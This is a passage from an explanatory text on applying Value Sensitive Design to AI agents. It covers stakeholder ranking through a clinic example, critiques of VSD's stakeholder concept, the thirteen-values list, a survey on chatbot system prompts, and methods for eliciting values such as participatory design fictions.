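> Ruth is 74 and has always phoned the clinic. The owner did not replace the receptionist who left two years ago, so a recording now tells callers to write. Ruth's hip hurts, and she wants to see her usual therapist before she visits her sister. Her grandson Leo, who is 19, has his own AI agent write for her, and the clinic's agent offers a slot in three weeks. Most patients have such agents by now, and they take cancelled appointments within seconds. Leo's agent can watch for one all night if Ruth shares her calendar and her medical letters.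 She shares them and gets an appointment on Tuesday. A man who writes his own emails had been waiting for that slot since March. In the spring the owner sells the clinic to a chain, which connects the clinic's agent to the mailboxes of all forty branches. Leo sprains his wrist and writes to the branch near his college. The clinic's agent offers him Friday and, because his mother mentioned his panic attacks in an email when he was fourteen, asks whether he still has them.

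From the story, they add four new entries to the table: the chain's managers, patients who use their own agents, patients who still write for themselves, and children whose parents write about them. Leo, one of these children, is fourteen now, and his mother's email about him may already be in the mailbox. Ruth was already in the table, among the patients who only phone, but they had assumed that someone would keep answering her calls.

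They also agree on events that will make them go through the whole table again:

- The agent gets a new permission, such as reading treatment notes or taking payments.
- A new group starts giving it instructions, for example the therapists.
- The supplier changes the underlying model, which may sort medical questions and booking requests differently. The owner asks the supplier to announce such changes, since nobody at the clinic would otherwise know.
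- The agent starts to work by phone or in another language.
- The clinic cuts its phone hours or loses its receptionist, so that people who could avoid the agent no longer can.
- More than half of all bookings go through the agent.
- Patients' own agents begin to write to it.
- Another organisation buys the clinic or gets access to the mailbox.
- Someone complains who does not fit any row of the table.
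- A year goes by without any of these.

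## Deciding whose claims count most

The clinic's table now has sixteen rows, and the owner could easily add more, such as patients' employers or a nearby rival clinic. Friedman and colleagues admit that some designs may make every human an indirect stakeholder. This is a practical problem because a team can interview only a few groups.

In 2006, Friedman and colleagues offered the rule of thumb that a team should give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, or to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Their 2017 survey repeats the rule and adds that strong effects deserve priority particularly when they involve a moral issue.

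Suppose an AI agent plans routes for a delivery company and starts sending lorries down a narrow lane all night. The thirty people who sleep there get priority because the effect on them is strong. So do the several hundred thousand people across the city who breathe slightly worse air, because there are so many of them. A café on the old route that sells a few fewer coffees has lower priority. The rule leaves open whether the thirty come before the several hundred thousand, and how strong an effect must be to earn priority.

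The rule also covers only indirect stakeholders, on the assumption that a team will consider the direct ones anyway. That works for office software with a few dozen users. But if an agent writes to thousands of strangers, they are all direct stakeholders by the 2006 definition, so a team that builds one should apply the rule to both kinds.

VSD also requires legitimation, which means giving an argument or evidence for including a group in the design process. Friedman and colleagues write that the reasons for leaving a group out can be equally important. The delivery company might include the residents of the lane because it has measured the noise at night, and leave out the café because its loss is small. The café's owner can then dispute that reason, which would be hard if the company had never mentioned the café.

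Less powerful groups may need more than this, because a manager can ask why anyone invited them. The 2017 survey suggests that a project's explicitly supported values, which are the ones it has publicly agreed to serve, can help. If the delivery company has committed to quiet nights, its designers do not have to defend inviting the residents each time.

### The prison owner and the alien

Legitimation requires a team to give a reason, but VSD does not define what makes a reason good. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (July 2026), Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues argue that this leaves the concept of a stakeholder too weak to guide designers. They claim that it includes some people who should be left out and misses others who should be included.

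They treat a thought experiment as a kind of argument in which one states a claim, imagines a situation, varies one feature of it and works out what follows. If a concept leads by valid steps to an absurd conclusion, the concept is probably flawed. They require the imagined situation to resemble the real problem without making the answer trivial, each step to follow from the ones before it, and the premises to represent the criticised view fairly. They also warn that a thought experiment cannot replace interviews, because it doesn't show what people actually think.

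Their imagined situation is a tool that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which judges use when they pass sentence. It resembles COMPAS, a real program that journalists audited in 2016, finding that its predictions were skewed along racial lines. Ajmani and colleagues vary the social role of one person and take two premises from VSD:

1. A person is a stakeholder if and only if the person interacts with the tool or the tool affects the person.
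2. A person's perspective should be valued if and only if the person is a stakeholder.

Because the second premise uses "if and only if," it requires designers to value every stakeholder's perspective, but it also implies that they have no duty to value anyone else's.

The argument gives a sensible result for a judge. She interacts with the tool, which makes her a stakeholder, so designers should value her perspective.

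The tool also affects the owner of a for-profit prison, although he never uses it. If it overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and his income will rise. Under VSD, this makes him a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value. Ajmani and colleagues find this unacceptable, because putting profit first has done serious harm in prisons. They object that designers cannot use VSD's concept of a stakeholder to justify refusing to invite him, though they don't expect designers to start inviting prison owners.

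Ajmani and colleagues assume that such tools have no meaningful effect on a legislator who makes policy on them but never uses one. She is therefore not a stakeholder, and designers need not consult her.

One objection is that the tool does affect the legislator, because unhappy voters can remove her from office. Ajmani and colleagues reply that this would not apply to a legislator with a seat for life. Even she might stand trial one day and have the tool predict her behaviour, but that is true of everyone. Counting that possibility would also make a corrupt legislator more of a stakeholder than an honest one.

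To get around this dispute, they invent a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy for them. It lives light years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it doesn't care what happens here, but it will give its view on any policy question. By the first premise it is not a stakeholder, although many people would say that designers should listen to an elected lawmaker.

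### Two repairs

The first repair comes from research on organisations, where Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed in 1997 that a company's stakeholders have at least one of three attributes: legitimacy, power and urgency. Stakeholders with more of these attributes rank higher. Ajmani and colleagues give the example of a researcher rushing to finish a paper on tools that predict reoffending. She has urgency but no legitimacy or power, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood compare such people to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears".

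Ajmani and colleagues then test legitimacy on its own. They define it as an obligation, an idea they take from Phillips (2003), in *Stakeholder Legitimacy*, and replace both premises:

1. A person is a legitimate stakeholder if and only if the tool has a moral or contractual obligation to the person.
2. A person's perspective should be valued if and only if the person is a legitimate stakeholder.

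A tool cannot owe anybody anything, so the obligation belongs to the people who build or deploy it. They owe the prison owner only what they owe everyone, such as respect for basic human rights, and he is not a client who pays for the tool, so his claims are not among those that count most. According to Ajmani and colleagues, the alien's claims are among them because the public elected it to make policy, including policy on this tool.

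The second repair keeps VSD's definition of a stakeholder and adds a rule for ranking stakeholders' perspectives. The rule draws on Critical Race Theory, a school of thought about how racism works through laws and institutions. Researchers who brought the theory into computing argue that designers must put the perspectives of systemically marginalised people first. Ajmani and colleagues apply this to a man from a racial minority who has a previous conviction. He is a stakeholder because the tool helps determine his sentence, and since he belongs to a marginalised group, his perspective takes priority over the prison owner's.

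The first repair removes the prison owner from the group whose perspectives designers should value. The second keeps him in the group at a lower rank and still excludes the alien, because it does not change the definition of a stakeholder.

### Testing the argument

The weakest part of the original argument is its second premise, that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder. Under VSD, the prison owner is a stakeholder because the tool affects him, but the team only has to give a reason for consulting him or for not doing so. It could satisfy this duty of legitimation by writing that he profits when the tool exaggerates a defendant's risk, and that it will not consult him because a sentence should not depend on anyone's profit.

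Ajmani and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that their account of VSD is broad, but say it captures how much VSD leaves to the designer's discretion. However, this defence undermines the premise, because if designers may choose which stakeholders to prioritise and which to leave out, being a stakeholder does not by itself settle how much anyone's perspective should count.

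The premise also fails because VSD does not discourage designers from consulting non-stakeholders. One method in the 2017 survey has designers work on laws, regulations and company policies together with the technology. One team that used it wrote a legal addendum to a software licence to protect the privacy of people whose phones reported their location. A team that worked this way on a sentencing tool would soon need to talk to lawmakers. The survey also counts institutions as possible stakeholders. A tool that changes how courts apply laws plausibly affects the legislature that made them, even if it affects no individual member. The alien holds office in an institution on Earth, so its own distance and indifference may not matter much.

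"Valued" is also ambiguous, since a team can hear what someone wants without giving it to them. The designers of UrbanSim, the city simulation, separated the values their project explicitly supported (fairness, accountability and democracy) from those that stakeholders might hold, such as property rights, open space and room for businesses to expand. A team that builds a sentencing tool could likewise record the prison owner's interest and still refuse to serve it, because the project supports fairness. The record would also help the team see that his company shouldn't supply the data.

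This separation does not always keep such interests out. The UrbanSim team had committed itself to democracy, so it decided that the simulation should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance. A team with the same commitment would consider the prison owner's wishes alongside everyone else's. Whether a team can exclude his wishes therefore depends on the values it has chosen to support, and Friedman and colleagues leave each project to choose the ethical theory behind those values.

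The first repair defines a legitimate stakeholder as someone to whom the tool's makers owe something, but it counts the alien as one because the public elected the alien. Winning an election gives the alien authority over the tool, but doesn't show that anyone owes the alien anything. By Ajmani and colleagues' own standards, the step is therefore invalid without a further premise.

Phillips separates normative legitimacy, which rests on a direct moral obligation to someone, from derivative legitimacy, which belongs to those who can help or harm an organisation. Organisations have to take account of the second group because of what they owe to the first. The alien would have derivative legitimacy because it can ban the tool, and the designers should listen to it because of their obligations to the public.

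The prison owner may fit that description too, since with good lobbyists he can help or harm the project. Ajmani and colleagues cite a newspaper article about the lobbying power of for-profit prisons. The repair could admit the alien and exclude the owner only if it depended on where a person's power comes from and treated votes differently from money. The owner could also qualify by buying the tool, which would create a contractual obligation to him.

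Ranking people by all three attributes causes a further problem because one of the attributes is power. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (2021), a review of the work that followed the 1997 paper, describes the task as explaining how managers identify stakeholders and judge their salience, meaning how much attention they should get. Such an explanation can be accurate without being good advice. If a design team followed it as advice, people with power would get still more attention, and a worker afraid to complain would get less.

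Giving priority to marginalised people has the opposite effect, and it is the more useful repair because it gives a reason that everyone can see and dispute, as legitimation requires. Some evidence suggests that it would also help in practice. Ajmani and colleagues cite work by Stapleton and colleagues, who found that including parents in the design of algorithms for child welfare services gave a richer understanding of where those algorithms might fall short. But the priority does not settle a conflict between two marginalised groups. The convicted man's neighbours, for example, may belong to the same minority as he does, and some may be afraid of him.

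The thought experiments reveal two weaknesses in VSD, though they do not show that it obliges anyone to value a prison owner's perspective or discourages anyone from consulting a legislator. First, the rule of thumb ranks people by how strongly a system affects them, and the tool could affect the prison owner's income very strongly. The survey's remark about moral issues helps, but a team still has to judge whose interest raises the moral issue. Second, an elected body's right to decide on a tool does not come from being affected by it, so a stakeholder table needs a separate place for whoever is entitled to decide.

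### Ranking three groups at the clinic

The owner and the receptionist have time to interview perhaps a dozen people. They start by comparing three groups from their table. About 80 patients use only the phone, and some may wait weeks longer in pain because the agent gives away cancelled slots at night. Perhaps 2,000 people appear in old emails that the agent can read, though most will never notice any effect. Five insurers receive confirmations of attendance that no person has checked, and occasionally one may pay for a visit that never took place.

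| Group | Rule of thumb | Legitimacy, power and urgency | Priority for marginalised people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who only phone | Joint first: strong effect | Second: the clinic owes them care and their pain is urgent, but they have little power | First, if age, disability or language keeps them from writing |
| People named in old emails | Joint first: large group, some effect | Third: the clinic owes them confidentiality, but they have no power and no deadline | Joint second: no disadvantage that they all share |
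| Insurers | Third: small group, slight effect | First: they have contracts, can withhold payment and want confirmations by the end of the month | Joint second: not marginalised |

The insurers rank last under the rule of thumb but first when the owner counts all three attributes. If she considers only legitimacy, as Ajmani and colleagues do in their tests, all three groups pass and she can't rank them. She decides to treat the insurers' first place as a prediction that she will be tempted to deal with them before anyone else, because they can hold back money.

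Because marginalised people take priority, she looks more closely at the patients who phone. One is a lawyer who likes to book from his car, and another is a woman whose hands shake too much to type. With help from the receptionist, who knows most of the callers, she splits the row into people who prefer to phone and people who have to.

They write down whom they will consult, and why:

- **Patients who have to phone:** They get most of the interviews, because the agent can delay their treatment and they cannot use the faster route.
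- **People named in old emails:** The clinic will not contact them, since that would mean telling them that someone had written about them. The receptionist will speak for them, and the owner notes that this is a weak substitute.
- **Insurers:** They get a letter instead of an interview, because they can already insist on a signature from the staff.
- **The rival clinic:** It may lose patients to the agent's quick replies, which makes it an indirect stakeholder. The owner leaves it out because she owes it nothing beyond fair competition.
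- **The data protection authority:** The agent hardly affects it, but it can rule on whether the agent may read referral letters. The owner enters it in a new column for those with authority over the agent, and will ask for its guidance before the agent goes into use.

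## Turning benefits and harms into named values

The clinic's owner now knows whom to consult, but her table still lists only effects, such as a lost appointment or a fast reply. To repair a harm, a design team has to know why it matters to the person harmed. Suppose an agent reads a letter aloud in a crowded room. Turning the volume down would help someone who minds being overheard, but not someone who minds that the agent opened the letter.

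In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues derive values from effects in three steps. The team lists the benefits and harms for each stakeholder group, matches each benefit or harm to one or more values, and then works out what the most important values mean.

### From an effect to a value

Some effects are already described by the name of a value. For example, the team can record an invasion of privacy as a harm to privacy. Other effects involve several values. In the study of office windows, a worker whose mood improves in front of the screen gains in psychological welfare. The worker may also gain in creativity, productivity and health, but only if a better mood leads to those things, so someone should test each of these causal claims. Early results from that study show why. People looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but when they looked for 30 seconds or more, the real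 window did more to relieve mild stress.

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues connect the benefit of a robot's companionship to psychological welfare, but also to accountability, identity and moral personhood (whether the robot itself deserves moral consideration). Another team might easily have named only psychological welfare.

Personas can help a team think of effects, but the 2006 chapter warns that they encourage stereotypes, because an invented person needs traits that seem to belong together. For example, a team that invents a lonely widow as a user of a companion app probably won't make her a retired bond trader who wants to discuss finance.

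### Definitions that a team can check

A working definition should be a few sentences long, because a book-length discussion would be hard to design with. Philosophical literature is useful because it often supplies criteria that a study can look for.

Without a definition of the value at stake, people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it did harm. *Trust Online* (Friedman, Kahn and Howe, 2000) describes research in which adolescents considered a case where someone opens another person's computer file without reading it. Some called this a violation of privacy. Others said that nobody was hurt, or that no right was violated because the person had not read anything.

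An agent that searches a mailbox raises much the same problem. The 2006 chapter defines privacy as a person's right to determine what information about them others may receive, so a team has to decide whether the agent counts as one of those "others". If it does, the search itself is the harm; otherwise, privacy is harmed only if the agent passes information on to a person. The team has to choose one of these interpretations before checking the agent's logs for violations, though the logs can be used to check either.

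*Trust Online* is also the source of the definition of trust as a relationship between people, which builds on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier. On this account, trusting someone depends on three judgements:

- **Vulnerability:** how much harm could I suffer? Lending a large sum takes more trust than lending a small one.
- **Good will:** does the other person care enough to avoid harming me? A close friend probably does, and a stranger may not.
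- **The bounds of the relationship:** which harms is the other person answerable for? People trust engineers to meet current earthquake standards. If an earthquake beyond what any building can withstand destroys the house, the engineers have not betrayed them.

*Trust Online* also distinguishes a breach of trust from a betrayal. Amazon's customers assumed that its staff had written the site's book recommendations, then learned that publishers sometimes paid for a place among them. The paper treats this as a breach that Amazon could repair, because the recommendations were not central to its dealings with customers. TRUSTe, a non-profit that certified websites' privacy practices, was in more danger because critics accused it of failing at what it existed to do.

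Value Sensitive Design distinguishes trust in people from reliance on technology because their failures need different remedies. Suppose an agent that pays a household's bills pays too much. If it misread the invoice, the remedy is a better check on amounts. But if its maker takes a commission for steering customers to more expensive suppliers, the software may be working perfectly, and more testing won't restore trust. If the agent was deceived by a forgery that would have fooled any bank, the household may not be able to reasonably hold the maker responsible.

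People do talk about trusting an agent, and an interviewer shouldn't correct them. The definition helps afterwards, when the team sorts their answers. It also suggests specific things to find out, such as whether customers know what they could lose if the agent makes a mistake, and who they think would be held responsible.

Agents make good will harder to judge. *Trust Online* points out that people look for cues to it in their surroundings, but an agent can produce a warm, concerned message even when no one at the company has thought about the customer. The paper also observes that buyers need less trust in a seller when they have a well-designed limit on their financial risk, so a guarantee to refund every wrong payment reduces how much customers have to trust the company.

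### The thirteen values

A team that can't name the value at stake may find it in the list Friedman and colleagues published in 2006. The definitions below are shortened, and the examples are new.

| Value | Meaning | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being | A care robot notices a fall and calls for help |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath something | A design agent reuses one client's drawings for another |
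| Privacy | A say over what others may learn about oneself | A booking agent tells a hotel about its user's illness |
| Freedom from bias | No systematic unfairness to people or groups | A letting agent's AI answers foreign names last |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use the technology successfully | A banking agent cannot follow a caller who stammers |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will and feel betrayed | A companion app's maker uses confidences to sell things |
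| Autonomy | Being able to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals | A calendar agent fills every hour its user leaves free |
| Informed consent | Agreement that is informed and voluntary | An agent waits for everyone's yes before recording a call |
| Accountability | Actions can be traced to whoever is responsible | A log shows who told the agent to delete a file |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration | An agent sends a supplier eleven reminders in one night |
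| Identity | A sense of who one is over time | A writing agent makes a poet's letters sound like a bank's |
| Calmness | A peaceful, composed state of mind | An agent interrupts dinner to have each purchase approved |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations | An agent orders five deliveries where one would do |

The first nine values depend largely on two traditions in moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and rights and the other with consequences. Friedman and colleagues added the last four because they often matter in system design.

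They call the list a heuristic, meaning a prompt for ideas, and say it omits many values, including compassion, humour, loyalty and musicality. The items also overlap, but are listed separately because each has its own literature and vocabulary. For example, the booking agent that mentions an illness probably violates informed consent as well as privacy. A team should therefore be wary of counting entries, since the same harm can appear under several headings.

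### Whose values are they?

A value can also get onto a team's list because the designers happen to hold it. Value source analysis separates the designers' personal and professional values from those of the project and the stakeholders. The project's values often come from a public process or a funder's requirements.

The method comes from UrbanSim, a city simulation. *Informing public deliberation* (Borning, Friedman and colleagues, 2005) reports that UrbanSim's stakeholders disagree fundamentally. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project required them to treat economic development even-handedly. According to the 2017 survey, they scheduled regular design reviews to keep their preferences from dominating. The survey doesn't report what the reviews found, so the case is better evidence that a team can notice its bias than that the team can correct it.

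Two of the project's values, fairness and accountability, had clear technical consequences. Fairness meant the simulation could not favour one form of transport, so it had to model walking as well as driving, and walking requires a finer map. For accountability, the team published the source code and the list of known bugs, and a real traffic light in the laboratory turned red whenever the software failed a test. They also started the model with data from 1980, ran it forward to 1994 and compared the result with what had happened in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon.

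The designers represented stakeholders' values in the interface as indicators, which are measurable results of the simulation. Someone who cared about open space could see how many acres of rural land would become urban each year, and someone worried about segregation could see how concentrated poverty was. The designers did not have to decide which of these mattered more.

For a company that buys an agent, the developer's training of the underlying model is another source to consider, because the company's instructions have to work within that training.

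### What a list can hide

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as Lived Experience*, argued that VSD's procedures could make designers less sensitive to values. Designers who start with a ready-made classification of values tend to look for what is in it, and may overlook what people care about in their own terms. They also objected that VSD gave too little guidance on fieldwork and tended to put conceptual analysis first. They wanted designers to begin by discovering values in a particular place, and presented three field studies to show how.

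Their main tool was photo elicitation, in which participants photograph their own lives and the researcher then interviews them about the pictures. This lets participants choose the topic, which they can't do when a researcher asks them to comment on privacy.

Le Dantec had used the method with homeless people in an American city to learn how technology, from mobile phones to bus passes, affected their daily lives. A phone helped them keep in touch with family and avoid being seen as homeless. The 2006 list includes identity but defines it as people's own understanding of who they are. A designer who kept to that definition could easily miss the wish to look like anyone else.

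The field studies show that people will reveal values without being shown a list. They are weaker evidence that a list would have hidden those values, because testing that would require a comparison with a team that used one.

VSD researchers have conceded much of this. The 2017 survey warns that people can misuse such lists to favour the listed values over equally important ones. But Friedman and colleagues defend the lists because they get designers started quickly and help justify the work in companies where nobody has considered values before. They recommend supplementing the lists with stakeholder interviews, drawings and stories.

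In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) go further, although Borning co-wrote the 2006 chapter. They argue that VSD "overclaims" in several respects, including its position on universal values, and that this has discouraged people from adopting it. They would keep the lists but put them in context. They also want publications to give participants a stronger voice and make clear who the researchers are. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) still count framing and prioritising values among the method's large open problems.

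The critics are right that a team should talk to people before showing them the list. Once people have seen the thirteen headings, the team can't find out what they would have said without them. After those conversations, the team can still use the list to check for values nobody mentioned.

### Chatbot users and the thirteen values

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) presented the list to AI users as part of a study of system prompts, the instructions developers give a chatbot, which take precedence over what the user types. Most companies keep these prompts secret, although they can contain plain value judgements. For example, in July 2025 xAI deleted a line telling its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then added a similar line three days later.

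The researchers sorted 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, such as the AI's role, communication style and safety rules. They then surveyed 109 people from 19 countries, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant saw three of the topics and, for each one, chose up to five of the thirteen values as most important. Participants then rated all thirteen values on a five-point scale for system prompts in general.

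Privacy was rated highest, with almost 80% of participants calling it extremely important. Freedom from bias and human welfare followed. Environmental sustainability and identity came last, but even they averaged above 3 out of 5. When participants could choose only five values, freedom from bias came first and privacy dropped to third. Their choices depended on the topic: courtesy and calmness were popular choices for communication style but not for other topics.

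The order therefore depends partly on how researchers ask. The paper is also inconsistent about which values more than half of participants chose across the topics. Its detailed results list freedom from bias, trust and privacy, while its summary leaves out trust and adds human welfare and accountability. We can conclude that these users cared a great deal about privacy and bias, but not that one matters more than the other.

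Other survey answers showed concerns that the list doesn't include as separate entries. Participants divided 100 points among ten possible benefits of system prompts and gave the most to safety and security (16.3 on average) and to accurate, reliable answers (16.2). About 89% wanted to see the hidden instructions, at least in certain situations, and 79% wanted some influence over them.

Most of this fits into the list with some effort. Safety belongs partly to human welfare, transparency to informed consent and control to autonomy, but accuracy has no obvious place. Even when a value is on the list, people may not recognise their concern in it. Autonomy was not among the six values that averaged above 4, although four in five participants wanted influence over the instructions. These results come from different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but a team that only asked people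 to rate "autonomy" would have underestimated how much they wanted control.

All the participants spoke English and had used conversational AI, more than half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and about two thirds had a university degree. They judged chatbots they use themselves. Someone who gets an email from a stranger's agent might rank the values differently and care more about courtesy.

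### The clinic's values

The owner and the receptionist fill in the table for three groups and leave the insurers for later, because the insurers will only get a letter. They write a definition of each value that somebody could check against the appointment calendar, the agent's messages or patients' answers to a few questions.

| Group | Benefit or harm | Value | Working definition for the clinic |
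|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who have to phone | Harm: slots that come free at night go to people who write | Freedom from bias | Patients with the same need wait equally long, whether they phone or write |
| Patients who have to phone | Benefit: the receptionist has more time for calls | Courtesy | A caller reaches a person and can finish explaining |
| Patients who write | Benefit: they can change an appointment at any hour | Autonomy | One reply is enough to reverse anything the agent has done |
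| Patients who write | Harm: they may describe an injury to an AI without knowing it | Informed consent | They know that an AI answers before they write, and can reach a person instead without waiting longer |
| Patients who write | Harm: they may take the agent's kind words for the receptionist's concern | Trust | They know which person at the clinic will answer for a mistake |
| People named in old emails | Harm: the agent may use what others wrote about them | Privacy | The agent uses nothing about a person that came from someone else's email |
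| People named in old emails | No benefit found | None | None |

The privacy definition is too broad for the case of the woman who wrote about her father's swollen knee. She gave the agent information about someone else, and it needed that information to answer her. The rule now covers only messages from earlier conversations.

Then they mark where each value came from. Privacy is a project value, because the clinic owes its patients confidentiality regardless of what anyone prefers. The owner also makes equal waiting times a project value. Autonomy turns out to be mostly the owner's own value. She likes to arrange everything herself at midnight and had assumed that patients do too. The other values are guesses about what patients want.

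The receptionist adds an empty row under each group for values that patients may name themselves. One may be talking to someone who remembers details such as which knee was the problem, which she thinks is why several patients phone when they could write.

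## Asking people about an agent that does not exist yet

Most of the values in the clinic's table are guesses about what patients want. The owner will find it hard to check them by asking patients, because the agent is not running yet and questions like "How important is autonomy to you?" get poor answers even about technology people use every day.

### A judgement, then "why?"

Asking directly lets people define a topic in their own words, but people hold many ideas they cannot describe on request. Someone who would be furious to find a neighbour reading her letters may struggle to say what privacy is. VSD interviewers therefore usually ask about something specific, such as an imagined situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. They work out beforehand what the value consists of, so that they can recognise a concern about privacy even when the person never uses the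 word.

Friedman and colleagues write in their 2017 survey that interviewers typically ask whether it is "all right or not all right" for a technology to have some feature, and then ask why. The people on the plaza answered a question like this about the camera above them.

Interviewers often need to ask "why?" more than once. VSD researchers give the example of an older person who dislikes the idea of video cameras in her home. When the interviewer asks why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, because then they won't worry that she is alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. The family's wish to know that she is well conflicts with her wish to control what they find out. When the interviewer asks why again, she says that she might have a new friend, which is none of their business. Her objection is about privacy, so a designer could try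 a sensor that reports a visit without taking a picture.

For people who have no settled opinion, the survey suggests describing two opposed views, each with its reason, and asking which is closer to their own. For example, an interviewer could say that some people like an agent to book a table at once because it saves time, and others want to see the booking first because they share a calendar. Another technique is to vary one feature by degrees. Munson and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be with a search of public records by state, by city, by home address and finally by name. A team could ask in the same way about an agent that reads today's mail, this year's mail or ten years of mail.

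It also helps to show people a mock-up. Denning and colleagues showed several to patients with implanted heart devices to learn how they would feel about different ways of keeping hackers out. The mock-ups included a bracelet with a password on it and a password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. The researchers kept them rough so that the designs would seem easy to change. With an agent, a person can play the part of the software. Freier had children play noughts and crosses against an on-screen character that a human operated, then asked them whether the character deserved moral consideration.

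### The Nanny Bot

A story costs less than either. In a participatory design fiction, the researcher writes the beginning of a story about a future technology, and participants complete it. Liao and Muller, who proposed the method for AI, describe four uses of fiction:

- **As a probe:** participants read a finished story and discuss which values the technology in it supports or hinders. Draper and colleagues did this with focus groups on care robots for older people.
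- **For rewriting:** participants change the characters, the plot or the ending. The model is Augusto Boal's Theatre of the Oppressed, in which actors performed short dramas in the street and encouraged surprised passers-by to alter the outcome.
- **For completion:** participants write the missing part of an unfinished story.
- **For joint creation:** a group builds a story together, and people can pick up one another's concerns. Liao and Muller mention village women in China who documented their lives in photographs to influence policymakers.

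Their own example, "The Nanny Bot", is of the third kind. The parents have to go back to full-time work with unpredictable hours, so they need a nanny for an extra hour or two at the end of the day. On the Bot Store's website, they copy the specifications of a robot that close friends have bought and begin to adapt them to their own family. The text breaks off here for the participant to continue. In the final paragraph, which is already written, the parents accept their friends' settings for everything else and look forward to the robot's arrival.

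Liao and Muller stopped the story at a shopping decision because most people have shopped, and a familiar situation makes it easier to imagine an abstract technology like a robot nanny, whose values few people have thought about. They also chose it because shopping requires choices, so participants have to spell out what matters to them. The story includes the friends' settings so that participants compare their own values with other people's. Because the story ends before the robot arrives, participants can go on to imagine what their choices would lead to.

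Six volunteers took part in interviews and writing tasks, and there was a short group workshop at a 2017 meeting of the Human Computer Interaction Consortium. In interviews, the researcher could ask why people made each choice, which showed how they ranked their values and where those values conflicted. People who wrote on their own were more willing to explore what happened afterwards. A group would have struggled to agree on one robot, so the workshop participants designed the shop's inventory instead, listing every feature a customer should be able to specify.

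Some answers matched values on VSD's list of thirteen. Participants wanted a robot that was punctual and never had accidents, which Liao and Muller classed as accountability. Other answers were specific to childcare. Participants cared about family traditions, including language and habits, and wanted a robot that would "encourage interaction with others" as the child grew up. They differed widely on privacy and on how much the robot should decide for itself.

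A second story asked how the owner of an apple orchard should choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants rejected the idea that the owner had to choose one or the other. One suggestion was to employ people to pick the most expensive varieties and use robots for the rest.

The evidence is thin. Liao and Muller call their results preliminary and did not compare the stories with ordinary interviews. Their study shows that people can complete such a story and that the stories reveal values. The most persuasive finding is family tradition, because it is not listed separately among the thirteen values and a team working from that list could have missed it. But a parent might have mentioned it just as readily if an interviewer had asked "why?" twice.

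### Between writing rules and learning from behaviour

Liao and Muller also wanted such stories to help AI developers, who were trying two main ways to build agents that respect human values. The first is to code values into the agent as rules, constraints or ranked preferences, often taken from a general ethical theory. Such rules can be too rigid, and a theory about maximising welfare is little help in deciding whether a nanny should speak the grandparents' language.

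The second route is to have the agent learn values from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a system observes human actions and infers the goals that best explain them. This takes a lot of data. Some researchers gathered it by asking many people about versions of the trolley problem, in which a vehicle is bound to kill someone and the respondent chooses whom. But people's choices about a fatal crash are little help in working out how they want a robot to look after a baby.

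Participatory design fictions could help bring people's values into an agent in two ways. In the first, researchers analyse the completed stories and turn the values they find into constraints. In the second, they use the open-ended stories to identify which decisions people care about, then write narrower scenarios about those decisions, with fixed options. They put these scenarios to many more people, and the agent learns from the options those people choose. Liao and Muller also suggest presenting an agent's own actions as stories, so that people can react to them while developers are still training it.

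They did not test either proposal. Their participants' reactions were "highly diverse and individualized", so a rule drawn from one family's story might contradict another family's story. Still, the first proposal is practical even for a small organisation that buys its agent, because the organisation can add what it learns to the agent's written instructions. The second needs far more stories than a clinic could collect.

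### Distant futures and polite groups

Later studies show more clearly how the answers can mislead. For *I Beg to Differ* (2019), Cheon, Sher and colleagues ran five workshops with 25 students from fields including design, the humanities and engineering. Each student wrote a "futuristic autobiography", a short story about their own future life with a robot shared by a community, and modelled part of it in Play-Doh and wire. The students then repeated both steps in pairs or threes.

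Some participants turned the task into science fiction. One story, set in "the year 252525", was about a private investigator who hunts rogue robots, and it would not help anyone design a robot for a neighbourhood. Other stories stayed very close to the present. One student imagined a drone that took photos and emailed them in a zip file. Cheon and colleagues regard this closeness to the present as a drawback if the aim is to find radical ideas, but it is useful to a team whose agent will start work next year.

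Modelling with Play-Doh made people think more practically. One student remarked that on paper she could have a robot fly without thinking about how. For an agent that writes emails, a printed email with a time and a sender's address could have the same effect.

The researchers had mixed the groups in the hope of a lively debate, but they saw "soft conflicts", meaning muted yet important disagreements. Students compromised easily over appearance. One wanted a robot that looked human and his partner did not, so they gave it arms and fingers and put a flower on its head. Students dropped moral disagreements without resolving them. When one student said that people could vent their frustration by beating a robot, another replied that punching bags exist for that, and the group soon moved on. Another group disagreed about whether a grocery robot should serve everyone or only certain people, such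 as those with physical impairments, and did not discuss it further.

None of these moral disputes affected the final designs, so anyone who looked only at the models would have missed them. Cheon and colleagues found them by recording and transcribing the conversations. They suspect that students were reluctant to criticise someone else's imagination, and they recommend recruiting people with more at stake. Any team can also copy their practice of giving each participant a form to fill in alone at the end, for thoughts they had not wanted to share in front of the others.

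Another remedy is to keep people apart at first. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, a paper they first released in 2023, set out three activities for designing a chatbot or voice assistant. In each, the agent's makers and a group of outsiders work separately before they combine their results:

1. The makers list what the technology can do, using metaphors to explain it, while the outsiders write value scenarios. Together they match abilities to scenarios and discuss whatever is left over.
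2. The outsiders name and rank the values in those scenarios, and the makers turn the matched pairs into design requirements. Together they decide which requirements to keep.
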